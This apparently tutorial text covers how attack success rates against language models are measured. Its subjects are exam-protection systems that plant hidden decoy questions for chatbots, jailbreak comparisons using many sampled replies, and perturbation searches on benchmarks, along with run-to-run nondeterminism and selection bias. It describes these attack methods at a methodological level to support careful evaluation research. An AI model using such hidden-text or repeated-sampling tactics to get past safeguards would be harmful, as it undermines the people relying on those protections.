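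A teacher who protects an exam wants the chatbot to give the student no answer that earns marks, so garbled output, refusals and wrong options all count as successes. A student who gets a plausible wrong answer may hand it in, but one who gets a refusal knows that something is wrong and can try another way, such as typing the questions out. This took about 18 minutes for 20 questions in a small timing study by Shekhar and colleagues, the developers of DoPE. The overall exam score matters too. If a chatbot gets 95% on the unprotected exam, a protection with an attack success rate of 20% still leaves the student with 76%, assuming it turns no wrong answers into right ones.

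### Two systems for protecting exams

DoPE, which hides a rewritten question in the exam file, is evaluated with two separate measures. The prevention rate counts refusals and unusable output, including gibberish. The attack success rate excludes refusals and is the share of answered questions on which the model picks the decoy, the wrong option that the hidden text is meant to make attractive. Neither measure captures clear wrong answers other than the decoy.

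The result tables in the DoPE paper have columns for prevention and detection but none for attack success. Detection means recognising from a set of answers that the student relied on AI. For multiple-choice items, the correct option scores 0, the decoy scores 1, and other wrong options score something in between. The system flags a submission if the weighted average of its scores reaches a threshold. For GPT-5.1 on multiple-choice questions, one version of DoPE had a prevention rate of 99.3% and a detection rate of 85.2%. These can't both be shares of the same replies, because a refusal doesn't choose the decoy. The paper also describes its headline figure of 96.3% in two different ways. In the abstract, it covers both prevented exams and answers that follow the decoy, but in the conclusion it is a refusal rate.

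The decoy is the right answer to the hidden question, so picking it doesn't show that a model lacks knowledge of the subject or reasons badly under pressure, even if the teacher counts the answer as a success. To check whether the model is answering the hidden question, a tester can give it that question as ordinary text. If the model picks the decoy about as often as it does with the protected file, the protection works by swapping the question, and the tester should describe it that way.

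*INTEGRITY SHIELD* (Shekhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a second system from the same group and measures prevention per exam and detection per question. An exam file counts as protected if the model's output contains no usable answers. The detection score is the share of answers that match the planted decoy. When tested on GPT-5, the stronger version of the system scored 93.6% on prevention and 92.8% on detection.

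The prevention and detection rates can't share a denominator. Suppose a model refuses nine of ten exams with 20 questions each, and picks the decoy on 18 questions in the remaining exam. Prevention is 90%, and detection, counted only where the model answered, is also 90%. But the model picked the decoy on only 18 of the 200 questions, or 9%. The comparison of accuracy by question type is easier to interpret. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 96.2% without the protection to 7.8% with it.

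The paper also gives the number of exams as 30 in one place and ten in others, and neither number can produce exactly 93.6% in a single run (28 out of 30 is 93.3%). Its example of the decoys uses a question about computer networks whose correct answer is B. The lighter version of the system steers all four models towards B on that question, which may be a misprint. If it isn't, the "attack" leads to the right answer, and any student who knows the subject matches the pattern that is supposed to reveal AI use. A tester should confirm that every decoy is wrong for the visible exam before counting a match as a success.

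### Testing a separate defence takes four runs

Because a filter or cleaning step can also damage clean items, the tester needs four runs on the same items: clean and perturbed, each with and without the defence. Here is an invented example with 200 items, showing the number of correct answers:

| | No defence | Defence active |
|---|---|---|
| Clean items | 160 | 148 |
| Perturbed items | 120 | 140 |

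The defence alone lowers the number of correct answers on clean items from 160 to 148. With the defence active, perturbing the items lowers it by another 8, to 140, compared with a drop of 40 when the defence is off. Someone who ran only the clean items without the defence and the perturbed items with it would see a fall from 160 to 140, and might attribute all 20 lost answers to the attack.

The defence gains 20 correct answers on perturbed items and loses 12 on clean ones. If a share a of incoming items is perturbed, the defence helps when 20a > 12(1 − a), or a > 37.5%. For a service that rarely receives perturbed items, it does more harm than good, unless an error caused by an attacker is much more serious than an ordinary one.

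These are net figures, so the tester should also keep the four answers to each item together. Otherwise, an item that the model gets wrong on clean text because of the defence can be counted as a successful attack. The denominator should be the 148 items that the model got right on clean text with the defence active if the aim is to measure the perturbation's added effect under the defence. It should be the original 160 if the aim is to measure what a user loses compared with the unprotected model.

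When a filter blocks a suspicious input, the model gives no answer, so the usual rule counts the item as a harmful flip. But the operator may want tampered questions to be blocked, while blocking a clean question is a false alarm. The tester should report blocked tampered questions, blocked clean questions and wrong answers separately. The example assumes that the attacker prepared the perturbations without knowing about the defence. An attacker who can test against it might find edits that reduce the number of correct answers by more than 8.

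### Comparing two success rates

People use success rates to compare two models or two attacks. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions under which such comparisons are meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, requires the quantities behind the two rates to be comparable. The second, measurement validity, requires each rate to measure its quantity accurately. For example, comparing three-year survival under an old treatment with two-year survival under a new one fails on coherence, however many patients take part.

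Their examples come from tests of whether a model will comply with requests it should refuse, but their argument about counting also applies to multiple choice. One study compared two attack methods and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The researchers generated only one reply per request for the method that scored 31%. For the other, they generated 392 replies per request and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one. With 392 tries, even an attack that works on 1% of tries would succeed at least once on about 98% of requests, since 1 − 0.99^392 is about 0.98.

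Repetition alone can look like a powerful attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each unaltered request to a Llama 2 model 50 times at a high temperature, counted a success if any reply complied, and got a success rate of 83%. The best of 17 methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, although that study judged replies slightly differently.

When testers try several edits per multiple-choice item, the success rate depends on what they count. Lan and colleagues distinguish a rate per item, where one successful edit is enough, from a rate per edit, where every attempt counts. If a tester tries four rewordings of the spoon question and one works, the rate per item is 100% and the rate per edit is 25%. Pooling methods raises the rate in the same way. On MMLU, eight separate text-editing methods had unchecked success rates against Jev of between 4.9% and 95.1%, but counting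 an item if any of them worked gave 99.5%, which can't be compared with the result of a single rewording.

Flawed test items can make a measurement invalid. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten test requests meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity and found that only one clearly did. A model that complied with the other nine hadn't necessarily done anything wrong, just as a model that picks A for the freezer question hasn't.

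It can also fail on the scoring. If α is the true success rate, the rate that a judge reports will on average be

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge counts and FPR is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. In one of their examples, the true rate is 50% for two models and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge catches 76% of the real successes on one model and wrongly counts 16% of the failures, while on the other it catches 90% and wrongly counts 30%.

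In a multiple-choice test, the parser is the judge, and right answers that it misreads as failures raise the FPR. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each model and each attack method. A tester who has estimated them from hand-checked replies can also turn the formula around:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the two models in the example, this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60, which both equal 50%. The correction is only as accurate as the TPR and FPR values used in it, and a small difference between the two magnifies any error in them.

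## How often answers change when nobody attacks

Some answers change without any attack, even when the parser is flawless and the rule for success is clear. The software may sample a different token, the server may round a number differently, or the tester may have put different solved examples in the prompt. To judge whether 60 harmful flips among 300 items is a lot, the tester has to know how many would have happened without the attack.

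### Rerunning the same prompt

A model's answer to the same question can change between runs even at temperature zero, where it should stay the same. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) tested five models at this setting with a fixed seed (the number that starts the software's random number generator). They ran each model ten times on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. On MMLU's college mathematics questions, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs for only 50% of the questions. It was right in every run on 44% of the questions and in at least one run on 88%, so on another 44% it was right in some runs but not others. On MMLU's public relations questions, its ten answers agreed for 92.7% of the questions.

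For *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (September 2025), researchers at IBM sampled at three temperatures, none of them zero. They asked each question in MMLU-Redux, a corrected selection from MMLU, ten times. This table gives the share of questions on which a model chose the same option at least nine times:

| Model | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53% | 25% | 11% |
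| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 79% | 62% | 50% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 74% | 49% | 34% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct | 96% | 91% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The smaller models' total scores barely changed from run to run. At temperature 0.7, the accuracy of Llama 3 8B Instruct had a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points across the ten runs, even though the model gave the same answer in fewer than nine runs on 38% of the questions. A tester who compared only the scores would think the model was very stable.

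Mixtral 8x7B gave almost opposite results in the two studies. It was the steadiest model in the IBM test, even at temperature 1. When Atil and colleagues ran it at temperature zero, its ten answers agreed on only 7% of the college mathematics questions. Their questions were harder and their criterion was stricter (ten matching answers instead of nine), but the main reason is probably the length of the replies. In most of their experiments, the IBM researchers asked for the letter first and stopped the model after three tokens. Atil and colleagues extracted the answer from written replies, and found that agreement fell as replies grew longer. They also used hosted services, which add another source of variation.

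Freyer and colleagues found agreement of 92% or more, which suggests that newer systems are more consistent on short answers. But a current model that reasons for thousands of tokens before choosing a letter has far more chances to reach a different answer than one that gives the letter immediately.

### How temperature zero can give two answers

Computers store only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, adds the other 0.4 and gets 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, then adds 100 and rounds 100.8 to 101.

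A language model adds up millions of such numbers for each token. The server usually handles several users' requests in one batch, and the batch size can affect the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argued in September 2025 that this is the main reason hosted models' answers vary at temperature zero. In a passage that the software developer Willison (2025) quotes on his blog, the company explains that server load varies unpredictably, and so does batch size as a result. The tester's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

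The company tested this on Qwen3-235B, a large open model. According to tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026), 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero produced 80 different completions, which first diverged at around token 103, long after a one-letter reply would have ended. When the company switched to routines that add the numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

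Number formats matter too, because a format with fewer digits rounds more coarsely. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) ran three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters with greedy decoding and changed only the batch size, between 4, 8 and 16. In bf16, a common 16-bit format, this changed the first generated token for 2.1% of the texts and the 20th for 25%. In fp16, which also uses 16 bits but keeps more digits, the figures were 0.4% and 3.6%. Khatri left one model out of the fp16 test because its numbers overflowed. In fp32, which uses 32 bits, no token differed at any position checked in 5,610 comparisons per model. The models were continuing film reviews and phone messages, where several words may fit about equally well, so a choice between four letters may change less often.

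Coarse rounding can also produce exact ties. For scores between 16 and 32, bf16 stores values in steps of 0.125, so 20.03 and 19.98 both become 20. The software then picks a token by an arbitrary rule, such as taking the first one in its list. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) found an exact tie between the two leading tokens in a median of 1.16% of greedy steps, and in up to 6.21% for some combinations of model and text.

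### The solved examples in the prompt

The model's scores depend on the whole prompt, so replacing the mammal question in the spoon prompt with one about volcanoes would slightly shift the probabilities of A, B, C and D. Putting the percentage question first would also shift them slightly.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, measured the two effects separately. For each benchmark, they drew 10 sets of examples, arranged each set in 10 orders, and measured accuracy on the same 500 test questions with each of the 100 resulting prompts. Their figure for order is the standard deviation of accuracy across the 10 orders of one set, averaged over the sets. Their figure for selection is the standard deviation across the 10 sets in one order, averaged over the orders. They tested 14 open models of up to 27 billion parameters, and GPT-5 nano:

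| | Order | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| All models and benchmarks | 1.97 points | 2.25 points |
| MMLU only | 1.72 points | 2.06 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.57 points | 2.62 points |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.34 points | 1.98 points |

Reordering the examples therefore matters almost as much as replacing them. The design measures accuracy once per prompt, so both figures also include any variation between reruns. But order effects persist to some extent. When Li and colleagues tried up to 128 orders on separate practice questions and picked the best, that order also came close to the best possible result on the test questions, though its advantage disappeared on a different benchmark. This persistence makes order effects more misleading than sampling variation. If a tester uses a lucky order for the unchanged items and an unlucky one for the changed items, accuracy will drop every time the tester runs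 those two prompts.

These figures measure the spread in accuracy, not how many individual answers change. Two orders of the same MMLU examples typically differ by about 2.4 points (1.72 × √2), or 12 of the 500 questions, so at least 12 answers must have changed between right and wrong. But if the changes went in both directions at random, it would take about 150 of them to leave a net difference of 12. The true number could be anywhere in that range or above it, so a tester has to compare answers item by item.

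Adding more examples doesn't reliably help. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples*, drew 5 sets of 20 examples, put each set in 20 orders, and measured accuracy after adding each example. Averaged over the orders, accuracy levelled off after about eight examples, but in individual orders it kept fluctuating up to 20. On one model and task, they also tried selecting examples that had done consistently well across different orders. Results became much steadier, but accuracy was lower than with randomly chosen examples. Their models are now old and had at most 13 billion parameters, and their tasks were mostly text classification, so the size of the fluctuations may not carry over to current models.

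### Where the right option stands

Models can also favour a position or a letter, whatever the option contains. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, tested this with 1,000 questions made of random words. Each had four meaningless options, and they randomly marked one as correct. Nobody can know the answers, so accuracy should be about 25%. They then moved the "correct" option to the same position in the test questions and in the five solved examples. Because the examples revealed the position, some of the 13 models reached median accuracies above 95%, and none averaged below 40%. GPT-OSS explicitly mentioned the example answers in its reasoning. Qwen3-8B didn't, but it consistently scored above 50%.

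Similarly, if both solved examples in the spoon prompt had the answer B, a model could get the spoon question right without knowing anything about heat. A perturbation that also shuffled the options would break this pattern, and the tester would record a harmful flip that the new wording didn't cause.

To reduce this bias, Nowak and colleagues replaced the letters with dashes and asked models to write out the chosen option in full. A second program then matched the text to the options. Across five real benchmarks, this cut the variance of accuracy between option orders to about a third on average. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options, the average improvement was practically zero. Many models scored highest there when the options were in their original order. Nowak and colleagues attribute this to position bias, but some models may also have seen the published questions during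 training.

A measure of consistency should be reported with the accuracy for each option order. One model might get every question right in ten orders and every question wrong in an eleventh, while another is right 90% of the time in all eleven. Both would score 0.82 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement between orders. A tester who happened to use the eleventh order for the changed items would record an attack success rate of 100% on the first model and about 10% on the second.

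### Why the same few items keep changing

Rounding, new examples and moved options all shift the model's scores. Under greedy decoding, whether a shift changes the answer depends on the margin, the gap in log-probability between the top option and the next one:

margin = log P(top option) − log P(second option)

The answer changes when the shift reduces the margin below zero. In the four invented items below, the top option is correct. The last column gives the chance that exactly one of two runs sampled at temperature 1 is right.

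| Top option | Second option | Margin | Greedy answer after the margin falls by 0.05 | Greedy answer after the margin falls by 0.5 | Two sampled runs differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 1% | 4.57 | same | same | 6% |
| 70% | 20% | 1.25 | same | same | 42% |
| 48% | 40% | 0.18 | same | changed | 50% |
| 45% | 44% | 0.02 | changed | changed | 50% |

Under greedy decoding, a small shift changes the answer only for the item in the last row, however often the tester repeats the experiment. With sampling, the answers to more items change, as the last column shows.

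Felicio, who studied how compression changes a model's greedy choices, derives an approximate formula for the share of choices that change:

share changed ≈ ρ(0) × average size of shift / 2

where ρ(0) is the density of margins close to zero, meaning the share of items per unit of margin. The division by 2 is there because only a shift towards the second option can change the answer. Suppose a test has 1,000 items and ρ(0) is 0.1, so that about 20 items have a margin below 0.2. A disturbance that moves every margin by 0.2, up or down at random, changes about 10 answers. All of them come from those 20 items, while the other 980 can't change at all. The overall rate of 1% is therefore a poor guide to any single item, since the chance is 50% for 20 of them and zero for the rest.

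The formula assumes that shifts are small, unrelated to the margin, and equally likely to go either way. The last assumption held well for compression, where about half of the shifts at close decisions went towards the second token. A successful hostile edit shifts margins mostly in one direction. If it reduced every margin by 0.2, it would change all 20 answers instead of 10.

When a model reasons before answering, the margin between the final letters only partly shows how easily its answer could change. If two words are nearly tied early in the reasoning, picking one instead of the other can change the reasoning that follows, and the model may then choose a different letter with high confidence.

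### Reruns compared with rewordings

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, measured the effects of both reruns and harmless rewordings. They tested tool-calling agents, which choose a software function and fill in its inputs, rather than multiple-choice answers, and scored each call as right or wrong. Three hosted models did the same 150 tasks ten times at temperature zero. The result changed at least once on one task (0.7%) for Llama 3.1 8B, three tasks (2.0%) for Llama 3.3 70B, and four tasks (2.7%) for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The researchers also ran four rewordings five times each, including one that removed extra spaces and one that added a general instruction to use the tools provided.

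They conclude that rewording causes 11 to 58 times as much variation as rerunning, but this comparison is misleading. They measured rewording by the standard deviation of differences on single tasks (10 to 19 points) and rerunning by the standard deviation of differences in the total score (0.28 to 1.1 points), where changes on separate tasks largely cancel out.

The appendix also gives the single-task figure for reruns, which allows a fairer comparison. Each difference on a task is −1, 0 or 1, so squaring the standard deviation gives roughly the share of tasks on which two runs disagree. For the median pair of wordings, the calculation gives:

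| Model | Two runs with the same wording disagree | Two runs with different wordings disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Compared with rerunning the same wording, rewording added no measurable disagreement for Llama 3.3 70B and roughly tripled it for Gemini. The ratio for Llama 3.1 8B is very large but unreliable, because its rerun figure comes from a single task that changed. Total scores for each of the three models differed by at most 2 points between the best and worst wordings. Chen and colleagues are probably right that, after a few reruns at temperature zero, a tester learns more from other wordings or more tasks than from further reruns. These results come from short calls to three services, though, and the rates for multiple-choice answers could be quite different. Harmless rewordings can also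 serve as a control for an attack if they resemble it closely enough.

### Measuring the variation in your own test

The rates differ so much between models that a tester has to measure them on the model and items being tested. Rerunning the unchanged prompt ten times on at least 150 items is a reasonable start. With too few items, the estimate is almost useless. When Chen and colleagues resampled their Gemini results, the 95% interval for the standard deviation between reruns was 0 to 6 points with 25 tasks and 0.4 to 2.6 points with 150.

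The share of items that ever change is a tempting summary, but it grows with the number of runs. An item with p = 0.9 produces both right and wrong answers in 27% of tests with three runs, 65% of tests with ten and 88% of tests with twenty. The share of pairs of runs that disagree doesn't have this problem. If the model answers an item correctly in k of N runs, that share is

disagreement = 2k(N − k) / [N(N − 1)]

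If a model answers the same question correctly in nine out of ten runs, 20% of the possible pairs of runs contain one correct and one wrong answer. The tester averages this percentage over all questions. Half of the average estimates how often a correct answer is followed by a wrong one when nothing has changed, because the wrong answer is equally likely to come first or second.

Ten runs are still too few to support a claim about one item. A model that answers an item correctly with probability 0.74 will get it right ten times in a row about 5% of the time, so ten correct answers don't prove that its answer is stable. Fifty runs are better, and the tester can save them for the items that matter.

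Ten prompts are a sensible minimum for testing the effect of the solved examples, each with a newly drawn set in random order. The estimated standard deviation of accuracy across prompts is uncertain by about a quarter of its value with ten prompts and about a third with five. The examples should come from questions outside the test, with their correct answers spread evenly over the answer letters.

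A single design can measure both sources of variation. The tester runs every unchanged item twice and every changed item once with each of the ten prompts, which takes 12,000 requests for 400 items. Comparing the two unchanged runs with the same prompt shows the rerun variation, and comparing unchanged runs across prompts shows how much the examples add to it. The tester then compares each changed item with an unchanged run that used the same prompt.

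In such a pair, everything except the perturbation has to stay the same, including the solved examples and their order, the order and labels of the options, the instructions, the temperature, the output limit and the model version. Testers who run the model on their own machine should also fix the batch size, number format and chip type. Testers using a hosted service can't control these, but they can alternate changed and unchanged items so that periods of heavy traffic affect both equally. They should also save whatever the service reports about the model behind each reply. Chen and colleagues set their script to stop if the model's name changed during the study. They also recorded a code that identifies the server's configuration, and saw 11 different codes for one of the Llama models and 8 for the other.

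A fixed seed makes the software draw the same random numbers on every run. With the same prompt, machine and batch size, this usually reproduces the answer, which is useful for finding bugs. But when Khatri changed the batch size, tokens changed even with a fixed seed and the software's deterministic mode on.

A fixed seed can also make an unstable item look stable. Suppose the model answers the spoon question correctly 70% of the time, and the tester reruns it ten times with seed 42. If the first answer is B, the other nine will be too. The tester concludes that the item never varies and blames the next wrong answer on the rewording, although another seed might have produced it with the original wording. Reruns meant to measure sampling variation therefore need a different seed each time.

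Setting the temperature to zero removes random sampling, but rounding differences can remain unless the tester also uses routines that ignore the batch size, or a setup whose outputs stay the same when the batch size varies, as Khatri's did in fp32. Even perfectly repeatable answers can depend on a tiny difference in probability. If a model gives its top two options 45% and 44%, it could choose the same letter in a thousand reruns and a different one after the tester adds a comma.

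## How choosing correctly answered items inflates the success rate

The usual attack success rate counts only items the model answered correctly at baseline. If answers vary between runs, some of those correct answers were lucky, and the model will get some of those items wrong next time even if the text stays the same. Even a perturbation with no effect will therefore have a success rate above zero.

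### The success rate of a perturbation that does nothing

In a hypothetical test of 100 items, the model always answers 60 correctly, answers another 30 correctly with probability 0.7 each, and answers the last 10 correctly with probability 0.2 each. The tester asks each item once in its original form and once with a perturbation that has no effect, so the two answers are independent and equally likely to be correct. The table shows the average result. The calculation doesn't come from a published study.

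| Items | p | Correct at baseline | Correct, then wrong | Wrong, then correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.7 | 21 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Total: 100 | | 83 | 7.9 | 7.9 |

The tester records 7.9 successes out of 83, or 9.5%. This is the false-success rate, and for independent answers it is

false-success rate = [sum of p(1 − p) over all items] / [sum of p over all items]

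The numerator adds up each item's probability of a correct answer followed by a wrong one. The denominator is the expected number of correct baseline answers.

Accuracy stays at 83%, because as many wrong answers become right as right answers become wrong. But the tester sees this only after sending all 100 items again. Many testers save money by attacking only the 83 items the model got right and counting the other 17 as still wrong. Accuracy then seems to fall from 83% to 75.1%, because this leaves out every item that could have changed from wrong to right.

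For a single try, the false-success rate can't be higher than the baseline error rate, here 17%. It equals 17% only if all the items have the same p. If the model always gets the same 83 items right and the same 17 wrong, the rate is zero. A tester therefore can't calculate the false-success rate from accuracy alone.

The tester can estimate the false-success rate from reruns of the unchanged items. Half the average disagreement between pairs of runs, which the tester already has from measuring ordinary variation, estimates the average of p(1 − p). Dividing this by the accuracy over the same runs gives the false-success rate. Calculating p(1 − p) directly from each item's share of correct runs would make the result about 10% too small with ten runs. Wang calls the average of p(1 − p) over the items the prediction variance, so readers can calculate the rate for any study that reports this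 variance and the accuracy.

Another route uses the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in right-or-wrong scores that comes from differences between items and not between runs. In terms of the ICC, the false-success rate is (1 − ICC) × (1 − accuracy). Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, reports both numbers for four small models that answered 2,000 MMLU-Pro items ten times each at temperature 0.7. The last column doesn't appear in the paper but follows from the other two:

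| Model | Accuracy | ICC | False-success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 37.0% | 0.780 | 13.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.6% | 0.735 | 16.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 44.9% | 0.894 | 5.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 47.7% | 0.958 | 2.2% |

An attack with a 15% success rate would be worth a closer look on Qwen 3, but on Llama 3.1 a tester could get the same rate by asking every question twice without changing the input.

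### Luck that doesn't repeat

Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If people pick cases because a first measurement was unusually good, the next will be worse on average, since some of the good results were luck.

Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, found a large example of this inflation in SkillsBench, a benchmark that tests whether coding agents do better with "skills", which are folders of instructions for particular kinds of work. Each agent attempted each task up to three times with skills and up to three times without. Zhang and Long selected the agent-task pairs that had a success rate of at least 80% without skills. Among these, skills seemed to lower the success rate by 16.1 percentage points. On runs that they had not used for the selection, the drop was 0.5 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 4.0 to a gain of 3.1.

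An attack test selects its items in the same way. People expect skills to help, so a 16-point drop looks suspicious, but a tester who expects an attack to do harm may accept the same drop.

Selecting wrong answers creates the opposite illusion, that a model has improved. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) sampled 128 answers from a Qwen3-8B model to each of a set of competition maths problems, then sampled another 128 per problem without changing the model. The model failed every time on 25 problems in the first round, but solved 7 of these at least once in the second. By a standard that some researchers use to show that training has given a model new abilities, the unchanged model had gained the ability to solve 28% of the problems it couldn't solve before.

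A cut-off that removes the false successes in one set of data may not remove them in the next. Each of the seven gains was a single correct answer out of 128, so requiring two correct answers would have removed all seven. But when Xu and colleagues made 110 such comparisons of the unchanged model with itself, the stricter rule still counted 5.8% of the unsolved problems as gains.

Regression to the mean can also occur alongside real changes. Cacioli compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 on items that Llama 3 had answered correctly in at least eight of ten runs. By the paper's statistical test, Llama 3.1 was worse on 105 of these 187 items and better on none, even though its total accuracy was 1.6 points higher. Cacioli attributes this imbalance partly to regression and partly to items near 100% having almost no room to improve. The share of items that got worse is also inflated because Cacioli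 had already removed the items that both versions answered correctly every time.

### Ten tries at each item

Most attacks try more than one edit. Suppose the tester makes up to ten perturbations for each of the 83 items, none of which has any effect, and stops at the first wrong answer. An item with p = 0.7 survives all ten tries only 2.8% of the time (0.7^10). The false-success rate for up to m tries is

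[sum of p(1 − p^m)] / [sum of p]

With m = 10, this gives 22.4 / 83, or 27%. More tries would barely raise the rate, because only 23 of the 83 items can fail.

That ceiling exists only because the model always answers the other 60 items correctly. A small chance of failure on many items raises the success rate much more in a search over several tries than in a single test. If the model answered those 60 items correctly with probability 0.98 instead of 1, the rate would rise from 9.5% to 11% for one try and from 27% to 41% for ten.

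Chouldechova and colleagues found the same pattern when they sent harmful requests to Llama 2 models under 49 sampling settings. The chance that a single reply complied stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one compliant reply in 49 rose with temperature, because more requests went from almost no chance of compliance to a small one.

Hou, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning*, built a search of this kind, called MASTER. One language model rewrites a problem that the target model has answered correctly, and another checks that the meaning is the same and that the target's new answer is wrong. The search makes up to 15 rewrites and stops at the first failure. Raising the limit to 50 increased the share of GSM8K problems on which Llama 3 8B failed from 64% to 88%.

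Hou and colleagues calculate post-attack accuracy on GSM8K by multiplying the original accuracy by the share of attacked problems on which the attack fails, so the result can't exceed the original accuracy. In the invented test, it would fall from 83% to 60.6% after ten perturbations that do nothing.

A control repeated the original problem as many times as MASTER had queried the model and counted a failure if any answer was wrong. MATH-500 is a set of harder maths problems.

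| Model | Benchmark | Failures from repeating the original | Failures from rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GSM8K | 68.0% | 94.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | MATH-500 | 78.1% | 88.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | GSM8K | 39.3% | 61.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | MATH-500 | 42.0% | 62.7% |

Hou and colleagues conclude that the attack, rather than repeated sampling, causes most of the failures. The table supports this only weakly, since repeating the original problem produced between 64% and 88% as many failures as rewriting it. The comparison is also flawed because the repeated questions ran at temperature 0.6, while the rewriting figures are identical to the paper's main results, which came from temperature zero. The rewrites may well have a real effect, but the difference between the two columns doesn't measure it.

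### What temperature zero does and doesn't fix

If the setup is fully repeatable at temperature zero, p is either 0 or 1 for every item, so p(1 − p) and the false-success rate on a rerun are both zero. In practice, a few answers can still change between runs. When Xu and colleagues ran 200 MATH-500 problems twice with greedy decoding, 16 changed between right and wrong. When they sent the requests one at a time, 4 did.

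A search creates a different problem, because every edit gives the model a new prompt. Suppose that 5 of the 83 correct answers are almost tied with a wrong option, so that any harmless edit, such as a synonym or an extra space, flips each of them with probability 0.4. Another 20 flip with probability 0.05, and the remaining 58 never flip. If the edits act independently, the results are:

| Test at temperature zero | Items that become wrong | Share of 83 |
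|---|---|---|
| Same prompt again | 0 | 0% |
| One harmless edit | 3 | 3.6% |
| Up to ten harmless edits, stopping at the first failure | 13 | 15.7% |

A tester who relied on the rerun would think there were no false successes and credit all 13 flips to the attack. The flips do show that the model is fragile on those items, but not that the chosen words are especially confusing, since almost any other words might also have flipped the answers.

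The MMLU attacks by Dubrovsky and colleagues run at temperature zero and search until they succeed or run out of edits. After each attempt, their program uses the probabilities of the four options to guide the search, so it should find near-ties faster than random editing would.

In one version, the program accepts an edit only if the target model answers wrongly while two other models answer correctly. This condition can make arbitrary edits look as if they harm only the target. If each edit independently has a 30% chance of making the target fail and a 70% chance of leaving each of the other two models correct, it meets the condition 14.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7). With ten such edits, there is about an 80% chance that at least one meets it. When the researchers used this version to attack Mistral-7B, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 69% to 71%, which could be the result of choosing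 edits on which Llama happened to be right.

### Asking five times before the attack

One remedy is to keep only items that the model answers correctly in five baseline runs out of five. In the invented test, all 60 stable items pass. An item with p = 0.7 passes 17% of the time, so about 5 of the 30 get through, and the items with p = 0.2 almost never do. The false-success rate becomes

[sum of p^5 × (1 − p)] / [sum of p^5] = 1.52 / 65.0 = 2.3%

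This is a quarter of the original 9.5%. But searching with up to ten tries per item raises the rate to 7.5%, or to 25% if the 60 stable items have p = 0.98. Five correct answers in a row are even weaker evidence of stability than ten, since an item with p = 0.55 is answered correctly five times in a row about 5% of the time.

Screening also changes what the test measures. Suppose an attack lowers the chance of a correct answer from 0.7 to 0.4 on the 30 middling items and does nothing to the others. This lowers accuracy on the full set by 9 points. But only 5 of those 30 items pass the screening, so the tester sees about 3 failures among 65 items, compared with 1.5 if the attack had no effect, and a difference that small is easy to miss. The tester learns something about the items the model answers reliably, but very little about the benchmark as a whole.

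### Fresh runs of both versions

A better remedy is to use separate runs for choosing and for measuring. The tester selects the items and searches for perturbations as usual, then sets aside the answers from those runs. The tester then reruns each original item and its chosen perturbation a number of times fixed in advance.

In the invented test, the search with ten ineffective perturbations "succeeded" on about 22 items. This is how often the model answers those items correctly:

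| | Original item | Chosen perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Runs used for the selection | 100% | 0% |
| Fresh runs, perturbations have no effect | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| Fresh runs, perturbations lower p from 0.7 to 0.4 | 65.7% | 38.3% |

The apparent effect disappears completely when the perturbations do nothing, and a real effect remains visible in the last row. (With a real effect, the search succeeds on 23 items, which is why the figure for the original differs slightly.)

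The original question has to be rerun along with the perturbation. In the middle row, the model still gets the chosen perturbation wrong in 34.5% of fresh runs, but it would get the original wrong just as often. A tester who reran only the perturbation could mistake that rate for proof that a third of the failures are reproducible. Hou and colleagues reran their successful rewrites five more times, and the model answered them correctly between 41% and 54% of the time, depending on the model and the benchmark. They conclude that the weaknesses are reproducible and not sampling artifacts, but they don't report fresh runs of the same original problems, so their results don't show how much of the failure rate comes from the rewriting.

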